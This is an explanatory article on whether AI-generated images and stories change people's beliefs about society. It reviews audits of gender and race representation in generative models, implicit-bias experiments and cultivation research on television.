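# Do depictions by generative AI models change what people believe about the social world?

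## What does it mean for a depiction to change a belief about society?

Generative AI models produce new pictures or text from a written request, called a prompt. Much of their output portrays people, and its mix of sexes, races and ages often differs from the mix in the actual population. Whether seeing this output changes people's beliefs about the actual population is an empirical question. Communication researchers have asked the same question about television since the 1970s, and psychologists and computer scientists began asking it about image search results in the 2010s. Experiments with AI-generated images are only a few years old. "Depiction" here means any picture or written portrayal of a person, whether people made it, a search engine retrieved it or a model generated it.

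In spring 2024, Sim, Brigham and colleagues, in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, asked Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, for a photo of a software developer one hundred times. Labelling software classed 92 of the faces as men and 2 as women. In the United States, women are 20.3% of software developers. A user who keeps making this request will probably see a man nearly every time. That could change at least five different things in the user's mind, several of which are easily lumped together as "bias".

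### Five things that could change

Most obviously, a depiction can change a user's descriptive belief, meaning what the user thinks is true of society. For example, a user might estimate that 25% of developers are women before seeing AI-generated pictures and 20% afterward. Employment statistics can be used to check whether the estimate became more accurate, which can happen even when the pictures are inaccurate. A user whose estimate dropped from 40% to 30% would have moved closer to the true figure by looking at pictures that were far from it.

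Someone's prototype of a developer is the kind of person they first think of as typical. Researchers can measure prototypes by showing people several faces and asking which one belongs to, for example, a financial manager. A descriptive belief, such as an estimate of the share of developers who are women, can change a lot without changing the prototype. About four in five American developers are men, so someone with an accurate estimate will most likely picture a man, and would still do so if the share of women fell to 2% and their estimate fell with it.

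Implicit associations are links between ideas that psychologists infer from reaction times. A person may sort the word "genius" faster when it shares a key with "he" than with "she", even if they sincerely deny that men are cleverer than women.

Depictions might also change a perceived norm, which is what someone thinks others do or approve of, as distinct from their own attitude. After seeing a run of pictures in which half the developers are women, a user could keep the same private opinion about women in the job but conclude that most people now approve of them. Finally, depictions might change behaviour, such as which of two applicants a manager interviews or whether a student signs up for a programming course.

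There is poor evidence for a chain in which pictures change associations, associations change beliefs, and beliefs change what people do. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures usually changed implicit scores a little, answers to direct questions less, and behaviour hardly at all. Where the data allowed (187 studies for direct questions, 63 samples for behaviour), they also tested whether the change in implicit scores accounted for the change in the other measure, and found no sign that it did. They acknowledge that noisy measurement could have hidden a link. But six procedures that made participants feel threatened changed behaviour by a moderate amount while leaving implicit scores about the same, which is hard to reconcile with any simple chain.

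Sim and colleagues found a similar split in their first experiment, where the pictures affected implicit scores but had no detectable effect on what participants said about men, women and genius. The editorial *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* concludes that implicit tests predict behaviour weakly and add almost nothing to what people report when asked.

Finding out whether pictures affect hiring requires measuring hiring itself, because the same belief can lead to different decisions. A manager who comes to think that women are rare in software might pass over a woman for that reason, or might make a special effort to hire her. The decision also depends on the applicant's record, the other applicants and what the manager's own boss wants.

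### How the Implicit Association Test works

Several of the experiments with depictions rely on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Sim and colleagues used a version about men, women and brilliance, with friendliness, also a positive trait, as the comparison. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts each with one of two keys.

*Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard test's seven blocks in detail. The first two are practice. In block one, participants sort words such as "he" and "she", using one key for men and the other for women. In block two, they use the same keys to sort words such as "genius" and "chatty" into brilliance or friendliness. In blocks three and four the two tasks alternate, so men and brilliance might share the left key while women and friendliness share the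 right. In block five, participants practice sorting men and women with the keys swapped. In blocks six and seven, women share a key with brilliance, and men with friendliness.

Someone who links brilliance with men more readily will respond faster when men and brilliance share a key. The score is the difference in average response time between the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of the person's response times. A positive score means the person was faster when men and brilliance were paired. In the first experiment by Sim and colleagues, participants who had seen no pictures of people averaged 0.20.

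IAT scores are noisy. When people take the test twice, their two scores correlate at about 0.50 on average. Greenwald and colleagues regard that as adequate for comparing group averages, but not for diagnosing an individual from one sitting. Researchers have also argued about whether a score of zero means there is no association, though this matters less in an experiment that compares groups. A bigger problem is that a person's first IAT tends to give a more extreme score than their second, for reasons nobody fully understands.

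### Baselines and random assignment

Suppose a researcher gives volunteers an Implicit Association Test (IAT), shows them pictures of women engineers, and tests them again. Their scores would probably fall even without the pictures, because scores tend to fall the second time people take the test. Greenwald and colleagues therefore recommend either a control group that takes both tests without the treatment in between or a practice IAT for everyone beforehand.

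When we compare people who already differ in their exposure, they may also differ in other ways that affect their beliefs. In their second experiment, Sim and colleagues found that participants who used image generators more often also agreed more with statements that men are more brilliant than women. The pictures may have influenced their beliefs, but gender could also explain the result. Men agreed with those statements more than women did in the first experiment, and if men also use image generators more often, that alone would produce the pattern. Randomly assigning people to see different pictures removes this kind of explanation, because the groups then differ at the outset only by chance, and we can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

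Random assignment still leaves open which group moved. In the first experiment by Sim and colleagues, some participants saw only stereotypic depictions, with four men for every request for an engineer and four women for every request for a nurse. They averaged 0.18 on the IAT. Participants who saw counter-stereotypic depictions, with the sexes reversed, averaged 0.10. Given only those two numbers, a reader might well conclude that stereotypic pictures strengthen the stereotype. The participants who saw nothing but objects such as books and DVDs, however, averaged 0.20. The stereotypic pictures had no measurable effect, and the movement came from the reversed ones. (A third experiment did not reproduce even that.)

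The 0.20 is a no-exposure baseline, meaning it comes from people who saw no relevant depictions. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) recruited 135 extra people per question who answered without seeing any pictures. Compared with them, both exposed groups had moved on three of the four questions, in opposite directions. On the fourth, only the group that saw the more inclusive pictures had moved. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* showed its control group fractals of the same size as the other group's AI-generated pictures of financial managers, so the task was similar but the control group saw no people.

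The choice of baseline can decide whether a result is significant. Sim and colleagues used two baseline groups in their second experiment. One saw only objects and averaged 0.15 on the IAT, and the other went straight to the IAT and averaged 0.18, a difference well within chance. The counter-stereotypic group averaged 0.11, which was not significantly lower than 0.15 and only just significantly lower than 0.18. The finding is fragile because it depends on which of two equally good baselines is used.

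The timing of the measurement also matters. If someone has just looked at twenty pictures of women in lab coats, an answer given two minutes later may reflect only that those pictures are still on their mind. A belief about society should last at least a week. Most of the studies that Forscher and colleagues pooled took place in a single session, so they cannot show whether a change lasted. Sim and colleagues, however, invited some participants back for another IAT about ten weeks later.

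Questions asked right after exposure can also produce demand effects, in which participants guess what the experimenter expects and answer accordingly. Sim and colleagues tried to prevent this with a cover story that participants were evaluating a prototype image generator, and had them count how many pictures looked like real photos.

### How large is an effect?

The natural unit for changes in descriptive beliefs is the percentage point. If the average estimate of women's share among developers drops from 25% to 22%, the change is 3 percentage points. It is also a 12% drop relative to the starting estimate, which sounds more alarming but describes the same change.

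IAT scores and agreement scales have no such unit, so researchers divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The result is called Cohen's d. In the example above, the means were 0.20 and 0.10 and the standard deviations 0.34 and 0.33, which gives a d of about 0.3. (The IAT's own D score is a different measure, which compares two sets of response times from one person.) A difference in percentage points can also be converted to Cohen's d. For example, a 3-point drop would be a d of 0.2 if individual estimates had a standard deviation of 15 points.

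Surveys of media use mostly report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. To set a correlation beside an experiment, one can use

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

The formula compares people one standard deviation above the average in exposure with people one below. When exposure and belief are both measured in standard deviations, the two groups are two units apart in exposure, so their average beliefs differ by 2r. Among people with the same exposure, the standard deviation of belief is √(1 − r²). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives d. Sim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.186 between using image generators and endorsing the brilliance stereotype, so d = 0.372 / 0.983, or about 0.38. An r of 0.10 gives a d of almost exactly 0.20. The conversion changes only the scale, so the cause of the correlation remains unclear.

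A d of 0.2 is on the small side even for social psychology, where Forscher and colleagues cite a median of 0.37 for effects in published papers. If answers in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.2 means that the curves overlap by 92%. A random person from the higher-scoring group would then score higher than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Nobody could notice such a shift by talking to the participants, and detecting it takes a large experiment. Sim and colleagues calculated that they needed 176 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.30. For a d of 0.20, they would have needed a little over 390 per group.

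### What is different about a generative model

Television viewers watch what producers have made, and people who search for images get existing pictures that many different people published and a search company ranked. A generative model makes a picture when the user asks for it and fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. If a user types only "software developer", for example, the model determines the sex of the person shown.

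What a model depicts by default depends largely on one company's decisions about training data and later adjustment, whether or not anyone there intended that default. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave the same four prompts, among them "a person" and "someone", to two commercial models. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced 6.3%. Wording also matters, at least for OpenAI's model, which produced almost only men for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone". Other defaults persist across versions of a model. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, found that programmers were at least 97% male in all four generations of Stable Diffusion that they tested.

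Companies do not always publish these figures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers tests for sexual, violent, hateful and other prohibited images, but includes no data on who appears when a user asks for an ordinary person.

The same default also reaches everyone who uses the model. Two users who ask for a picture of a software developer will get different faces, but the faces come from the same lopsided mix, and an update can change that mix for all users at once. Television networks and search engines also have this kind of reach, so the model's reach is new only in degree. The model differs more clearly in how directly the company that makes it can set the mix.

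This reach makes the effects harder to study outside the laboratory. If every user of a model gets the same default, researchers can't compare users who got it with users who didn't, and people who don't use the model are likely to differ from users in age, work and much else. A company could solve this by randomly giving some users a different default. Everyone else has to rely on experiments with simulated image generators, and on guesses about how many depictions an ordinary user sees, how often, and how much the mix of depictions differs from reality.

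## How do the people that generative models show differ from the real population?

Researchers can measure how far a model's mix of people departs from the real population by auditing the model. They send it the same kind of request many times and count who appears, which requires no human participants. The representation gap is a group's share of the depictions minus its real share. For women among the software developers that Stable Diffusion XL depicts, the gap is about −18 percentage points (2% minus 20.3%).

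Someone who asks such a model for ten developers has an 82% chance of getting no women. For ten developers picked at random from the actual US workforce, the chance would be 10%.

### How an audit works

An auditor starts with a prompt that leaves sex and race open, such as "a photo of a person", and generates many pictures because the output is partly random. With 100 pictures, Gupta and Brown put the margin of error at up to 9.8 percentage points in either direction. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions, which cuts the margin for each profession to about 1 point.

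Generating more pictures doesn't remove the effect of a prompt's wording, however. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, asked the image generator Midjourney for people in 67 occupations, once by name ("portrait of a doctor") and once by description ("someone who helps people in hospital"). Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the job. Each wording produced only one picture per occupation, so the result for any single job means little. But of the 15 jobs where the sex differed between the two pictures, 13 showed a man when named and a woman when described, which is unlikely to be chance.

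Next, a person or a program labels each face. These labels record how someone looks, whereas labour statistics rest on what people report about themselves. Labelling sex from appearance seems to work fairly well. A reviewer agreed with Gupta and Brown's software on 48 of 50 images. In the audit by Sim and colleagues, the software didn't label 6 of the 100 developers as either sex, but even if all six were women, women would make up only 8% of the total. Race is harder to judge from a face, and human raters don't always agree either. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Choi, Chung and Sun, 2026), two people labelled pictures of intensive-care doctors by sex and race. Their agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.87 across sets of pictures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

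The real figure an auditor chooses for comparison can determine whether a model appears to misrepresent a group. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown used a workforce figure of 46% women, which averages janitors (about 29%) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%). Choi and colleagues found women in 60.3% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.0 made of children's intensive-care doctors. That share is too high compared with fully trained doctors in the field, of whom 49.6% are women, but not significantly different from the 65.2% among trainees.

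### Reflecting, amplifying and reversing a disparity

A model reflects a real disparity when each group's share of its depictions roughly matches that group's share of the real population. It amplifies the disparity when it shows an even larger majority, reduces it when it shows shares closer to half, and reverses it when it shows the real minority as the majority.

The size of a gap doesn't show whether a model amplifies or reduces a disparity. If a model shows 15 percentage points too few women in every job, it amplifies the disparity among engineers, who are mostly men, and reduces it among nurses, who are mostly women. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two kinds of distortion. It fits a curve relating the share of women in a model's output to their real share across 41 US occupations. The curve's height in the middle shows whether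 the model overrepresents or underrepresents women overall, and its steepness shows whether the model makes lopsided jobs more lopsided.

The table gives examples from several audits. One of them, *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, found that pictured eye doctors nearly matched real ones.

| Occupation | Model | Women in depictions | Women in US workforce | Real disparity | Source |
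|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye doctors | AI image generators | 31% | 27% | roughly reflected | *Demographic Disparities* |
| Nurses | Stable Diffusion XL | 95% | 87% | amplified | Sim and colleagues; Kamali and colleagues |
| Adult intensive-care doctors | Midjourney 6.0 | 9% | 27% | amplified | Choi and colleagues |
| Adult intensive-care doctors | DALL-E 3 | 78% | 27% | reversed | Choi and colleagues |
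| Social workers | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 22% | 82% | reversed | Gupta and Brown |
| Software developers | Gemini 2.5 (written profiles) | 85% | 20% | reversed | van der Linden and colleagues |

Averages across occupations are less trustworthy than these single cases. Van der Linden and colleagues found women slightly over-represented on a simple average. Their curve for all models together puts women's share 6.1 points too low in the middle occupation, but when they fitted the four models separately, three of the curves put it too high.

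### Image generators

In most audits, image generators show too many men. AlDahoul and colleagues found that about 90% or more of the pictures showed men in 16 of the 25 professions they chart. The training data do not fully explain this. Stable Diffusion XL was trained on the LAION-5B collection. Men and women were equally common in a sample of 88,714 images from that collection, but 65% of the model's pictures of "a person" showed men.

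The evidence is less clear for jobs that women dominate. Sim and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL showed women in 86% of its pictures of librarians and 90% of its pictures of receptionists. Gupta and Brown tested the same model on ten traditionally female jobs and found that 65.5% of the people it showed were men. Some of Gupta and Brown's prompts placed the person at work, while Sim and colleagues asked only for a face. Gupta and Brown also used different labelling software, on a setting that returns a label even when the program finds no face. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so the figure for social workers in the table deserves some caution.

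Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested newer commercial generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software. In male-dominated jobs, 93.0% of the pictures showed men, compared with 81.1% of US workers. In jobs with no strong stereotype, the figures were 68.3% and 49.8%. In female-dominated jobs, they were 22.5% and 17.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Contreras describes men as under-represented in those jobs, but the paper's averages show slightly more men than in the workforce.

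The models varied a lot. Amazon's Nova Canvas showed men in 64% of pictures for male-dominated jobs and 37.5% for female-dominated ones, so it reduced both disparities. GPT Image 1 showed men in 96% and 16%, respectively. Each percentage is based on about 25 pictures, so small differences between models are not meaningful, but the difference between these two models is large.

The same generator can show too few women in one study and too many in another. For *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) asked DALL-E 3 and Ideogram in March and April 2024 for pictures of Finnish occupations ranging from almost all women to almost all men. An accurate generator would have shown women in about half of the pictures. DALL-E 3 showed them in 39 of 311, and Ideogram in 153 of 291. In July and August 2024, Choi and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for intensive-care doctors and got far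 too many women. OpenAI may have changed something in between, or the difference may come from the prompts and occupations.

*Seeing Is Believing?* compared AI-generated pictures of doctors in 30 specialties with data from the English health service. Men made up 82% of the doctors in the pictures, compared with 47% of those in the health service.

Generators can show too many White people or too few. Balestri found that about 96% of the people in pictures generated from prompts such as "a person" and "someone" looked White. The labelling software classified no one as Black in 1,600 pictures from Google's model. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared eight generators with the world population, which it counts as about 11% White, and found that three of them made more than 80% of faces White. The same output would look much less skewed against the US population. In an audit by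 Choi and colleagues, however, 90.0% of the adult intensive-care doctors that DALL-E 3 depicted were non-White, compared with 45.6% of real ones. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that methods for adding diversity often produced people who were implausible in historical scenes, with Adobe's Firefly generator as an example.

Models can also show a disparity that does not exist in the real population. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women online appear younger than men in the same occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference at work. The study used nearly 1.4 million images from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, according to the news release on Scimex, *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*. Most of these images were not generated, but models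 learn from this kind of material. Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT write tens of thousands of résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names, and it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average.

### Stories and written profiles

Language models often err in the other direction, by overrepresenting women. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. They inferred sex from the main character's name, which matched hand labels in 98.8% of a sample. Women were typically the main character in 65% to 80% of a model's stories, and sometimes in more. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while at least 80% were men in only 5. In stories by an older model, GPT-2 XL, 82% of the characters were men.

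However, the order of the occupations by share of women barely changed. Jobs that people think of as masculine still had the fewest women, even when most of the characters in them were women. For all ten models, the ranking agreed better with people's ratings of how masculine each job is than with the labour statistics, though the difference was small for GPT-4o (rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.54). A reader of these stories would find a much larger share of women among lawyers than there is in reality, but still fewer women among mechanics than among nurses.

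*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a smaller difference between the sexes, about 2%, although women were again over-represented more often than men.

Van der Linden and colleagues asked four language models for more than 1.5 million short profiles of American workers. Each profile included the person's sex and ethnicity, so nobody had to guess them from a face. The profiles lacked variety. DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium each gave every worker in a typical occupation the same sex. In 27 of 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model reversed the real majority sex, and 20 of those reversals were toward women. For example, 23% of American chefs are women, but all four models made most of their chefs women.

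The profiles had too many Hispanic workers (by 17 percentage points on average) and Asian workers (12 points), and too few White workers (31 points) and Black workers (9 points). The shortage of White workers is probably overstated, because US statistics also count many Hispanic people as White, while the models gave almost everyone only one label. Black workers were nearly absent from many occupations. Some of the increases for other minorities followed stereotypes. For example, Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic.

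A person who uses AI for both pictures and stories may get conflicting impressions, even from one company's models. Google's Imagen 4 drew men for 96% of the male-dominated jobs in Contreras's study, while Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote profiles in which 78% of engineers were women, compared with 15% of real engineers. Both results may already be out of date. The newest image models in these audits are the two that Balestri tested in January 2026, and OpenAI has since released ChatGPT Images 2.5.

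### How often do people see these depictions?

According to AlDahoul and colleagues, millions of people use Stable Diffusion daily. Leppälampi and colleagues note that ChatGPT, which produces both pictures and stories, reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in 2022. To estimate people's exposure to these depictions, we would also need to know how many requests produce a picture or story about a person, how many of those requests leave the person's sex and race unspecified, and how many depictions each user sees.

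In the experiments by Sim and colleagues, participants who were shown pictures of workers saw 48 in a study lasting about 15 minutes. Someone who generated one picture of a worker each week, without describing the worker, would need about eleven months to see as many. The weekly rate is a guess, and an illustrator or a teacher preparing slides might generate 48 in an afternoon. But casual users probably get little exposure to a model's defaults from their own requests, and even less if they ask for "a woman engineer" or describe a particular person.

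People also see pictures that others generated. Choi and colleagues mention their use in patient leaflets and medical teaching, and Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, mention political campaigns. One generated picture in an advertisement can reach thousands of people who have never used a model and may not know that a model made it.

The audits don't measure this second kind of exposure, because somebody chooses which generated pictures to publish. A hospital that generates four pictures of a surgeon and gets three men and a woman may well print the picture of the woman. Published pictures will be more balanced than the model's output if many publishers do this, and less balanced if they prefer whatever looks most like a surgeon to them. To find out which happens, researchers would have to audit published AI images and compare them with the photographs and film that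 people see alongside them.

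## Do people who watch more television see society differently?

In the late 1960s George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, began to record how American television portrayed people, and then asked viewers about the real world. His theory, called cultivation, was that long exposure to television's recurring portrayals shapes viewers' picture of society. Hundreds of surveys have since found that people who watch more television give answers slightly closer to what television shows. Researchers still disagree about whether television is the reason.

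### Counting the people on television

*Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) reports that the project taped one week of network drama most years, covering both evening programmes and weekend children's programmes. Coders trained for about four weeks and then worked in pairs, noting who appeared, who hurt whom and who got hurt. Two pairs coded each programme independently so the team could check how often the pairs agreed.

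By 1979 the archive held 1,674 programmes. The major characters since 1969 included 3,222 males and 1,040 females, so about 24% were female. The representation gap was about −27 percentage points, larger than the −18 points for women in Stable Diffusion XL's depictions of software developers.

The team pooled all drama because they believed most people watched whatever was on and so saw much the same mix. This assumption was fairly realistic at the time, when three networks drew over 90% of the evening audience.

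### From character counts to survey answers

The team then surveyed people about how many hours of television they watched on an average day, and asked them questions about society that didn't mention television. For one question, respondents chose whether 1% or 5% of employed men work in law enforcement and crime detection. The team scored 5% as the "television answer" because television is full of police officers.

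Respondents were also asked about the chance of being involved in violence during a given week. The television answer was "about 1 in 10" and the realistic one was "about 1 in 100". In evening drama, 64% of major characters and 30% of all characters were involved in violence. The real-world figure the team used was 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people per year, so even someone who chose "about 1 in 100" for a single week was badly overestimating the danger.

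In *Cultivation Theory and Research*, Potter (1994) objects that neither of the two answers matches television or reality, and recommends asking people for a percentage instead. With only two options, a respondent who thinks that 3% of men work in law enforcement has to pick a number they don't believe. Researchers can count how many people picked each answer, but they can't tell by how many percentage points people's beliefs differ.

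The simplest analysis compares heavy viewers (over four hours a day in several of the surveys) with light viewers (under two). Gerbner and colleagues subtract the percentage of light viewers who give the television answer from the percentage of heavy viewers who do, and call the result the cultivation differential. In 1979, for example, they asked whether elderly people were the age group most likely to be victims of violent crime, which they were not. Among respondents over 55, heavy viewers were 13 percentage points more likely than light viewers to agree. The difference was 4 points among the middle-aged and −3 points among people under 30.

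### Estimates of facts and attitudes

In cultivation research, first-order effects are effects on descriptive beliefs, such as estimates of the share of men in law enforcement. Second-order effects are effects on attitudes and feelings, such as mistrust of strangers or the view that women should stay at home.

First-order effects are easier to test because researchers can compare a count of what television shows with a government statistic. To test effects on attitudes, they have to guess what lesson viewers draw. Crime dramas contain a lot of violence, but they usually end with the criminal caught or killed, and Potter points out that a viewer could reasonably conclude that the world is safe.

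Sometimes the two kinds of answer also don't match. Potter describes an experiment on question wording in which Ogles and Sparks listed 16 crimes and asked people how afraid they were of each one and how likely they thought it was to happen to them. Nearly 80% of the variation in fear was unrelated to perceived likelihood. For most of the crimes, fear was also more strongly linked to viewing than perceived likelihood was. So a finding that heavy viewers are more afraid of crime doesn't mean that they think there is more of it, and a finding about sexist attitudes may be weak evidence of how many engineers people think are women.

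### Mainstreaming

The relationship between television viewing and social attitudes varies by group. Gerbner and colleagues built an index of sexism from four survey questions, such as whether a woman should work if her husband can support her. In most groups, heavier viewers gave more sexist answers. Non-white respondents gave more sexist answers overall, but the heavier viewers among them gave slightly less sexist ones (r = −0.09 after statistical controls). Similarly, heavier viewers were more mistrustful among white respondents but slightly less so among non-white respondents (r = −0.10), who were more mistrustful overall.

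In what the team calls mainstreaming, groups that would otherwise disagree become more alike if their members watch a lot of television, because they all see the same portrayals. If this happens, an overall correlation understates television's influence, because increases in one group partly cancel out decreases in another.

The same report also proposes resonance, the idea that television has more influence on people whose lives resemble what they see on it. Among low-income city dwellers, who probably lived in more dangerous areas, the correlation between viewing and an index of beliefs and worries about crime was 0.26, or 0.13 after controls. Among high-income city dwellers, it was 0.05, or zero after controls.

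Mainstreaming and resonance can together explain almost any result. In the same survey, about 84% of people with low incomes gave the television answer on the chance of meeting violence, however much they watched. Among people with higher incomes, only 62% of light viewers gave it, and heavy viewers came much closer to the low-income figure. The team uses mainstreaming to explain cases like this, where viewing matters more for people with higher incomes, and resonance to explain cases where it matters more for people with low incomes. Both explanations may be correct, but neither pattern is much evidence for the theory unless researchers say beforehand which one they expect in which group.

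### How strong is the association?

*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) pooled 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples, going back to the 1970s. The average correlation between how much television people watched and how closely their answers matched what television shows was 0.107. The earlier *Two Decades of Cultivation Research* (Morgan and Shanahan) found a correlation of 0.09.

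A correlation of 0.107 corresponds to a Cohen's d of 2 × 0.107 / √(1 − 0.107²), or about 0.22. The square of the correlation, 1.1%, is the share of the variation in beliefs that is linearly associated with how much television people watch.

To put this in percentage points, suppose that people's estimates of women's share of some job have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that their correlation with viewing is also 0.107. The estimates of people one standard deviation above the average in viewing would then differ from those of people one below by 2 × 0.107 × 15, or 3.2 points, on average. My rough guess is that the standard deviation of viewing among American adults is about two hours a day, which would put the two groups nearly 1,500 hours of television a year apart.

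The average link between television viewing and beliefs hardly varies with the circumstances of the study. Hermann and colleagues found no general decline in the link over five decades, although it has weakened for total viewing. Total viewing was more closely related to beliefs than viewing of particular genres, as Gerbner would have expected. By contrast, *Is time of the essence?* (2026), which covers seven theories of media effects and 525,670 people, reports a general decline in effect sizes over the years.

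Hermann and colleagues also found larger correlations in smaller samples, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. A study of 100 people needs a correlation of about 0.20 to be statistically significant, while a study of 1,000 needs only about 0.06. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will be the ones that happened to find large correlations. The true average may therefore be somewhat below 0.107.

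In 2022 the same three researchers pooled 69 samples with 57,542 people and found a similar average correlation, 0.102, between viewing and traditional attitudes about gender roles. The correlation was weaker for attitudes about work and public life than for other gender-role attitudes. *Television Programming and Sex Stereotyping* (Herrett-Skjellum and Allen, 1996) pooled surveys and experiments separately and found in both that people with more exposure accepted sex stereotypes more.

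Researchers have studied estimates of who does which job much less. Potter cites a study by Carveth and Alexander, who asked college students how many women out of 100 were doctors, lawyers or housewives, and how many men were doctors, lawyers or police officers. The students' estimates for doctors and lawyers were related to their viewing. These findings bear closely on AI-generated pictures of workers, but they come from one study with a convenience sample.

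Much more research has examined how television depicts ethnic minorities than whether those depictions change viewers' beliefs. Callanan and Rosenberger (2017), in *Cultivation Theory*, review studies showing that local television news in the United States over-represents Black people as criminals. Many scholars claim that this makes viewers more punitive toward Black offenders, but according to the review, very few have tested the claim.

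Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, found an average correlation of 0.123 for social media, slightly higher than the figure for television. The correlation was higher in younger samples and in Asian samples, and lower in studies that measured active use. Exposure to specific content mattered more than total use, the reverse of the result for television. This is likely because two people who each spend three hours a day on social media may see almost entirely different content, so total use is a poor measure of what they saw.

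| Exposure and outcome | Independent samples | Correlation r | Cohen's d | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television and all beliefs | 406 | 0.107 | 0.22 | 1.1% |
| Television and gender-role attitudes | 69 | 0.102 | 0.21 | 1.0% |
| Social media and all beliefs | 66 | 0.123 | 0.25 | 1.5% |

### Could something else explain it?

People who watch a lot of television differ from people who watch little in education, income, age and free time, and any of these could affect their beliefs. If one such factor is the only link between viewing and a belief, the correlation between viewing and the belief equals the factor's correlation with viewing multiplied by its correlation with the belief. In the surveys that Gerbner and colleagues used, mistrust correlated at 0.12 with viewing and at −0.28 with education. To explain the whole association, education would have to correlate with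 viewing at about −0.43.

No single factor explained the association, and a small one remained when the team controlled for all the measured factors at once. But for alienation, the overall association disappeared when the sociologist Michael Hughes reanalysed the data with several controls together. Gerbner and colleagues accept this, but reply that a correlation of 0.14 remains among people who went to college, which they count as mainstreaming.

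Controlling for other factors usually shrinks the association without removing it. In one set of four correlations that Potter reports, the median fell from 0.16 to about 0.10 with six controls. In the 2022 analysis of gender roles, results from partial correlations or regressions, which normally adjust for other factors, averaged about 0.07.

Researchers disagreed most about the control for neighbourhood. Doob and Macdonald interviewed a random sample of people in Toronto and argued that living in a high-crime area accounted for the link between viewing and fear. Gerbner and colleagues replied that the link was strongest within the high-crime areas, and took this as evidence of resonance. This is a reasonable reply, because a difference between neighbourhoods can't explain an association among people who live in the same one. But it also implies that the link is weak or absent elsewhere.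 A later survey of over 2,300 Philadelphia residents found that people who watched more local television news were more afraid of crime, regardless of the local crime rate.

Paul Hirsch raised a different problem after reanalysing the national data that Gerbner's team had used. People who watched no television were the most fearful and alienated, but if television makes people afraid, they should have been the least fearful. They were a small and unusual group in 1970s America, so other things in their lives may explain their fear. By the same reasoning, other things may also explain the beliefs of very heavy viewers.

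Hirsch also objected that the team drew the line between light and heavy viewers in different places in different samples. The team replied that the terms were relative. Potter thinks this misses the point, because moving the lines can change the result. Potter divided the same schoolchildren into viewing groups in four ways and got a different pattern each time. Of the simple curves that Potter tried, the best fit for three of four beliefs used one divided by the amount of viewing. This curve is steepest among people who watch very little and flattens as viewing increases, but even it explained little of the variation in beliefs.

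### Do beliefs lead people to watch?

Frightened people may stay at home in the evening and so watch more television. They may also choose crime dramas to learn how to cope, or because the police win in them. Either would produce a correlation between fear and viewing even if television changed nobody's mind. McGraw Hill's *Cultivation Analysis* recounts that cultivation theorists respond by asking where the fear came from in the first place. But it could easily have come from a burglary down the street or an anxious parent.

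If viewers learn about crime from television, those who watch crime dramas should hold the most distorted beliefs about it. *Life according to television* (Bilandzic and Rössler, 2004) reviewed nine studies of crime programmes, and seven found no positive correlation between watching them and beliefs related to crime. In six of the nine, other genres were more closely related to those beliefs. One of the nine found that American school students who devoted more of their viewing to soap operas gave higher estimates of crime, while those who devoted more of it to action and adventure gave lower ones. This is hard to explain if students simply absorb the amount of crime they see, although they may have learned from action programmes that criminals get caught.

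Following the same people over time helps show whether the viewing or the beliefs came first. Gerbner and colleagues surveyed students at a New Jersey school over three years, starting when most were in early adolescence. Those who watched more television in the second year were more mistrustful and saw the world as more violent in the third, even after the team adjusted for their second-year answers, IQ and family background. But the influence also seemed to run the other way, since students' fear and mistrust predicted how much they later watched. As the team argues, both can be true, so a correlation from a single survey can mix the two effects.

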